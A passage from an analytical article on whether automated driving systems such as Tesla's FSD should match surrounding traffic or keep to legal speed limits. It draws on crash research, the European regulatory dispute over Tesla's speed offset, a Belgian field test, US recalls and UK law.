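where g is the original gap between the 85th-percentile speed and the limit. In the example, g is 8 mph. Ashenfelter and Greenstone found that average speeds on rural interstates rose by about a quarter of the increase in the limit. With k at 0.25, the limit on the street would settle at about 41 mph instead of 38, which is a fairly small drift. With k at 0.75 it would reach 62. Drivers on a city street may respond quite differently from drivers on an interstate, so neither figure is a forecast.

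The 2023 edition of the manual gives the 85th-percentile speed less weight. It lists recorded speeds as one factor among several, including crash history, nearby land use and the presence of pedestrians and cyclists.

### Speed variation and crashes

The safety argument for matching traffic goes back to David Solomon's 1964 study of American rural highways, which found that vehicles travelling much faster or much slower than average crashed more often than those near the average speed. But some of the slow vehicles had only braked to turn, for example into a driveway, when another car hit them. Craig Kloeden and colleagues reconstructed crashes in Adelaide in the 1990s and found no clear increase in risk for slower cars where the limit was 60 km/h. Above 60 km/h, the risk of a crash causing injury roughly doubled with each additional 5 km/h.

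Variation in speed may still matter. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre presented *Assessment of speed variance* (2023) to a United Nations working party on vehicle rules, and reported that widely varying speeds on the same road led to more crashes. It concluded that managing the speed of all vehicles works better than managing that of a selected few, which counted against a stricter rule for cars with driver assistance. The carmakers' association, OICA, wanted drivers to choose the speed, because a system may misread the limit or the situation. ETSC, the road-safety group, wanted the system to enforce the limit it detects, with an override through the accelerator pedal. The working party decided to let drivers choose, the option that the Centre's findings favoured.

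A car that keeps to the limit doesn't always increase variation, however. Suppose a share p of cars does 30 mph and the rest do 36. The standard deviation, a measure of how much their speeds vary, is

6 × √(p(1 − p)) mph

If the limit is 30 mph and the cars that exceed it all do 36, the standard deviation of speeds is 1.8 mph when 10% of cars keep to the limit, 3 mph when half do, and zero when all do. A few cars that keep to the limit therefore add some variation, but a large majority would remove most of it. On a street with one lane in each direction, even a single car doing 30 may make speeds more similar, because the cars behind have to slow down too.

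Speed is also dangerous in itself. The Highway Code gives the stopping distance at 30 mph as 23 metres, including the 9 metres the car travels while the driver reacts. If a child steps out 23 metres ahead of a car doing 36 mph, the car will still be travelling at about 23 mph when it reaches the child, even if the other cars were also doing 36.

### Speed offset and contextual speed

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) steers, accelerates and brakes in towns and on motorways, while the driver watches the road and remains responsible. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, gave it provisional approval on 10 April 2026 under a European procedure for technology that does not fit existing rules. It is now called Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe.

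In its assessment, the Finnish transport agency Traficom (2026) describes two ways the European version can exceed the speed limit. One is the speed offset, a setting that lets the car exceed the detected limit by a margin the driver chooses. The maximum margin was originally 50%, which would have allowed 45 km/h in a 30 km/h zone. The car may go that fast, but it continues to adapt to the situation rather than holding that speed as it would on cruise control.

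According to Traficom, the "contextual max speed" function adapts the car's speed to other traffic when the detected limit is uncertain or inaccurate. The function does not depend on a margin set by the driver. Tesla's *Article 39*, a collection of safety evidence for regulators, describes the function more broadly. In it, Tesla asks for permission, in certain cases, to drive at a speed appropriate for the surrounding traffic "even when this exceeds the detected speed limit".

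The person using the car sets the offset, while contextual speed comes from nearby drivers. A driver who sets an offset of 20% has deliberately chosen to allow speeding, but a recording of someone driving 36 in a 30 zone can't establish that the speeding was deliberate. If the setting carries over from one trip to the next, though, it may soon reflect only that the driver hasn't changed it.

Tesla gave regulators two reasons for the offset. The system sometimes misreads the limit and could then drive too slowly, and a car that keeps strictly to the limit could disrupt traffic when other drivers do not. Traficom accepted that the offset provides flexibility but pointed out that it also enables intentional speeding. The agency noted that any car can exceed the limit, with or without cruise control. It also expected that speeding might be very common with this system, because it is very common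 in Finland.

Sweden objected more strongly. Claims Journal's *Sweden May Oppose Tesla’s Supervised Self-Driving Tech in Europe Over Speeding Concerns* (2026) reports that the Swedish Transport Administration, in an April letter, recommended voting against the system unless Tesla removed its ability to exceed speed limits. The agency warned that allowing automated systems to "systematically exceed legal speed limits" could undermine both the law and the safety benefits of automation. Estonian and Danish officials replied that the driver remains responsible. That may settle who pays the fine, but not whether a manufacturer should let the system speed at all.

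In September, ETSC's *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026) called on the European Commission and member states to reject both functions. ETSC published a position paper on them the same day. According to Týden.cz's *Spor o Tesla FSD v Evropě sílí* (2026), ETSC argued that Tesla had not requested an exemption from the UN rules for the offset. Tesla's own summary of its requests is consistent with this, since it lists five exemptions, including one for contextual speed, and does not mention the offset.

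### Tesla's evidence that its cars match traffic

Tesla supports contextual speed with an analysis of 708 randomly selected moments from its engineering cars in Europe. At each moment, the function had raised the car's maximum speed above the detected limit, the car was exceeding that limit, and at least one vehicle ahead or behind was travelling in the same direction. After excluding low speeds, Tesla compared the car's speed with the median speed of the surrounding traffic in the remaining 680 cases. The car was faster than the median in only 12 cases, and in those it was no faster than the fastest vehicle nearby.

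This is reasonable evidence that the function follows traffic instead of leading it. It cannot show how often the cars speed, because Tesla selected only moments when they were speeding. It also leaves out empty roads, where there is no traffic to match. The comparison may also be partly circular, since Tesla included vehicles behind its cars, and a driver stuck behind a Tesla on a narrow road has to travel at the Tesla's speed.

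Tesla concludes that contextual speed corrects for wrongly detected limits. But a car that followed other cars at 36 mph past a correctly read 30 mph sign would pass the same test. To support the conclusion, Tesla would need to check the true limit in each case and report how often the detected limit was wrong.

Contextual speed is a slightly odd addition to Tesla's system, given how the system is trained. Its neural network learns to imitate "high quality and safe driving from humans", and trained operators have manually driven almost 2 million miles in Europe to supply examples. Choosing such drivers probably keeps some bad habits out of the training data. Contextual speed, however, lets ordinary drivers nearby influence how fast the car goes, whatever their habits.

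Tesla and the RDW also argue that the system as a whole is safe. In North America, Tesla found 40% to 69% fewer major collisions per mile with the system in use than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features, depending on road type. Tesla acknowledges that it did not adjust for weather, congestion or time of day. *Tesla gave European regulators misleading self-driving safety data* (Stan, 2026) reports that researchers consider some of the figures Tesla showed regulators misleading. The RDW denies that Tesla misled it, according to *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data* (NL Times, 2026).

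RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 1,000 test runs that the RDW carried out itself, in addition to using Tesla's figures. It also says that nearly 40,000 cars had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands after the approval "without any relevant incidents", an average of only about 600 kilometres per car. Someone dies on Dutch roads roughly once in every 200 million kilometres of driving, so 24 million kilometres is far too few to show whether the system prevents deaths. The incident record also provides no evidence about speeding, unless the RDW counts speeding as a relevant incident.

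### The Belgian test

*Tesla’s Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports on a test by Johanna.be, a Belgian group that campaigns for pedestrians and cyclists. The group tested the system over about 400 kilometres during three days in July 2026. The car exceeded the limit on most of the 30 km/h stretches tested around Brussels, averaging 44 km/h. Its screen often showed a limit of 50 even after showing that the system had recognised the 30 sign at the roadside.

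If the system was acting on the limit of 50 it displayed, the car broke the law by mistake, more like a driver who misses a sign than one who prefers to speed. Its speed of 44 was 47% over the actual limit of 30 but under the displayed limit. A large offset could also explain the speed, since 50% over the limit would be 45, but not why the screen showed the wrong limit.

The remedy for speeding also depends on its cause. If a system correctly reads a limit of 30 and its offset lets it exceed the limit by up to 10%, it can go no faster than 33. If it misreads the limit as 50, the same offset allows 55. So if misread limits caused the speeding in the Belgian test, a smaller offset would do little to prevent it.

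The wrong limit can mislead the driver too. Johanna.be compared the display to a passenger who keeps assuring the driver that the limit is 50. The driver is supposed to correct the system's mistakes, but a driver who trusts the screen will repeat them. Belgian officials and the RDW both stress that the driver must be ready to intervene, which is harder when the car displays the wrong limit.

The group's videos also show the car trying to overtake cyclists on streets where this is illegal. Overtaking cyclists is lawful on most roads, so a system that learns from human driving was presumably trained on many examples of it. The car may have detected the cyclists and copied this ordinary manoeuvre without recognising that special rules applied on those streets. If so, removing unlawful driving from the training data would not prevent the error, because the copied examples were lawful.

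Johanna.be also found that the car was cautious and courteous around pedestrians and cyclists, often giving way before it had to. A campaign group ran the test, which was small, so the results cannot show how often the system speeds across Europe. Belgium's official testing was also limited. newmobility.news' *Sweden asks EU to reject Tesla FSD over speeding issues* (2026) reports that the approval relied indirectly on the Dutch tests, along with 5,000 kilometres driven in one car.

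The Flemish transport ministry responded that this is "a learning system" that adapts over time. The RDW said it would consider the report as part of its monitoring. More driving data might help the system recognise cycle streets, but if local drivers often exceed 30 km/h, learning from them could make the speeding worse.

### A smaller margin and a possible vote

On 3 November the RDW announced that it had approved changes Tesla had requested, including a cut in the maximum speed offset from 50% to 10% (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). In its own notice, the RDW gives the system's new name, Tesla Assisted Driving. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整*, adds that the offset now returns to zero whenever the car starts, and that other speed-related functions are off by default. Drivers must also keep their hands on the wheel above 130 km/h, according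 to San Vicente (2026), in *Fini les excès de vitesse, Tesla met à jour son FSD*.

On a 30 mph street, the old offset would have allowed a driver to choose 36 mph, 20% over the limit. The new maximum is 33 mph, within the 4 mph margin that most of the AA's respondents considered acceptable. The offset also returns to zero, so a driver who wants to speed has to set it again on every trip, which makes the setting better evidence of what the driver wants.

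The changes may have persuaded some governments. Germany had said it would support the system if Tesla renamed it and limited the offset to 10%, according to 凤凰网. Finland had raised concerns in June but recognised the Dutch approval in November (Vimal, 2026, *Finland approves Tesla driver assistance system*).

EU-wide approval needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the population. The deciding committee had planned to meet on 1 December, but The Star's *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026) reports that the Commission moved the meeting to 15 December. The committee may vote then. Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving* reported on 2 December that twelve member states had recognised the Dutch approval, and that the Commission said everyone involved still thought further technical changes were necessary. If the committee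 rejects the system, the national approvals will lapse after six months.

A vote in favour would affect more than one manufacturer. ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* points out that the Commission would then have to propose changes to the UN rules on driver assistance. Traficom expects this to take about two years, after which other manufacturers could use the same technology. ETSC objects that the committee is therefore making general policy behind closed doors. The complaint seems fair, particularly if the new rules allow cars to exceed speed limits that elected governments have set.

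### Rolling stops and driving modes in the United States

American regulators have objected to one programmed violation. In February 2022 Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars because a function in a test version of Full Self-Driving let them roll through all-way stops at up to 5.6 mph. The function worked only if the car detected no relevant moving vehicles, pedestrians or cyclists nearby and every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less. Tesla disabled it with a software update and said it knew of no related crashes or injuries.

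Tesla's rolling stops were certainly deliberate, unlike many by human drivers, because its engineers had written down the conditions for not stopping fully. Those conditions were probably stricter than the ones many drivers apply, which is the best argument for the function. But the law requires a full stop, and Tesla had decided for thousands of drivers that one was unnecessary.

In Tesla's European tests on fixed routes through six cities, safety drivers intervened at 191 of 2,707 stop signs, or 7%, compared with 0.3% of pedestrian crossings. Tesla counts a failure when the driver takes over to keep the car safe or to prevent a breach of traffic law. It recorded no safety-critical events, so most of the interventions at stop signs may have been to prevent traffic violations. The published totals do not show whether the car tended to roll through the signs, stop in the wrong place or do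 something else.

In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation covering about 2.9 million Teslas, after 58 reports of traffic violations while the cars' driver-assistance software was in use. The reported violations included running red lights and entering lanes meant for oncoming traffic. These look more like machine errors than preferences copied from drivers, since few people defend either act. NHTSA can ask the manufacturer for records of what the software detected and planned, which would help distinguish a missed light from a decision to proceed, whereas no such records exist for a human driver.

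American drivers using Tesla's FSD can no longer choose their own speed offset. They choose among modes called Sloth, Chill, Standard, Hurry and Mad Max, and the software decides how fast to drive in each. In *Tesla’s FSD no longer lets drivers set their own speed*, Magid objects to losing the choice and reports that federal regulators were looking into Mad Max. A driver writing for Electrek stays in Standard because it is usually closest to the speed he wants. Records of his driving with the system on would show which mode he disliked least, but not which speed he preferred.

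Waymo's robotaxis have no driver to choose a mode or correct a mistake. In 2025 the company told *The Wall Street Journal* that it had made them more assertive because this was necessary in busy San Francisco traffic. A car can legally be more assertive, for example by taking a safe gap sooner or by no longer waiting for a pedestrian who doesn't intend to cross. But in September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, saw a Waymo car make an illegal U-turn and had no driver to ticket. In December the company recalled its software after cars had passed stopped school buses. It is not clear that the more assertive style caused either problem.

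### The careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim to make vehicles that drive themselves without supervision at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This is a higher standard than average driving. It is similar to the test for careless driving, in which a court compares the accused with a competent and careful driver. A driver cannot meet that test just by showing that everyone else drove the same way.

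A careful and competent driver may still sometimes do 33 in a 30 zone, so this standard alone would not rule out setting a car to drive slightly over the limit. But the Act also requires a self-driving vehicle to be capable of driving legally, which it defines as an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic offence. A car that occasionally misreads a sign might meet this requirement, but one set to exceed the limit seems unlikely to, because it would be certain to commit an offence on some roads.

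Tesla's supervised system is outside this part of the Act because the driver remains in charge. With a supervised system, the manufacturer can offer a speed and leave the driver responsible for using it, but if nobody is driving, the manufacturer has to justify the speed.

### Whether to match traffic or the limit

The case for matching traffic is strongest on fast roads with several lanes. A car doing 100 km/h while most others do 115 will attract tailgaters and force people to overtake. Its owner may also become impatient and switch the system off, losing whatever safety benefits it provides. The driver writing for Electrek says nobody wants a robot doing exactly 50 when the rest of the traffic is doing 60. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has said that people will die if approval is delayed. If the system prevents as many collisions as Tesla thinks, that benefit could outweigh the harm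 from a little speeding.

Opponents mainly worry that a common lapse would become a policy. Each person who speeds makes a separate choice or mistake, and may regret it, get a fine or slow down the next day, but software can repeat the same breach in every car that has it. Matching traffic at 36 would also remove a check on other drivers, because a car that kept to 30 on a narrow street would hold back the cars behind it.

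Some of the disagreement is about wrongly detected limits, and better signs and maps would resolve it. Few people would want a car to stay at 50 on a motorway because it had detected the wrong limit, but the case for following the traffic is much weaker when the car has correctly detected a limit of 30 on a street with children. Tesla's analysis combines the two situations, because it counts any speed above the detected limit without reporting whether that limit was right.

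ETSC earlier proposed enforcing the detected limit but letting the driver override it with the accelerator. This seems a sensible compromise for ordinary streets. A driver could still correct for a misread sign or finish overtaking, but would have to act each time. The British limiter worked in much the same way, and drivers seldom overrode it on 30 mph roads. The argument for matching traffic is stronger on crowded motorways, although the research on speed variation does not show how much danger a law-abiding automated car would add.

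Automated cars that match traffic could also distort the speed surveys that engineers use to set limits. If 50 of the 200 cars on a street copy the speed of the cars around them, the survey records at most 150 drivers' independent choices. An engineer who counts all 200 will overestimate how many people judged the prevailing speed reasonable.
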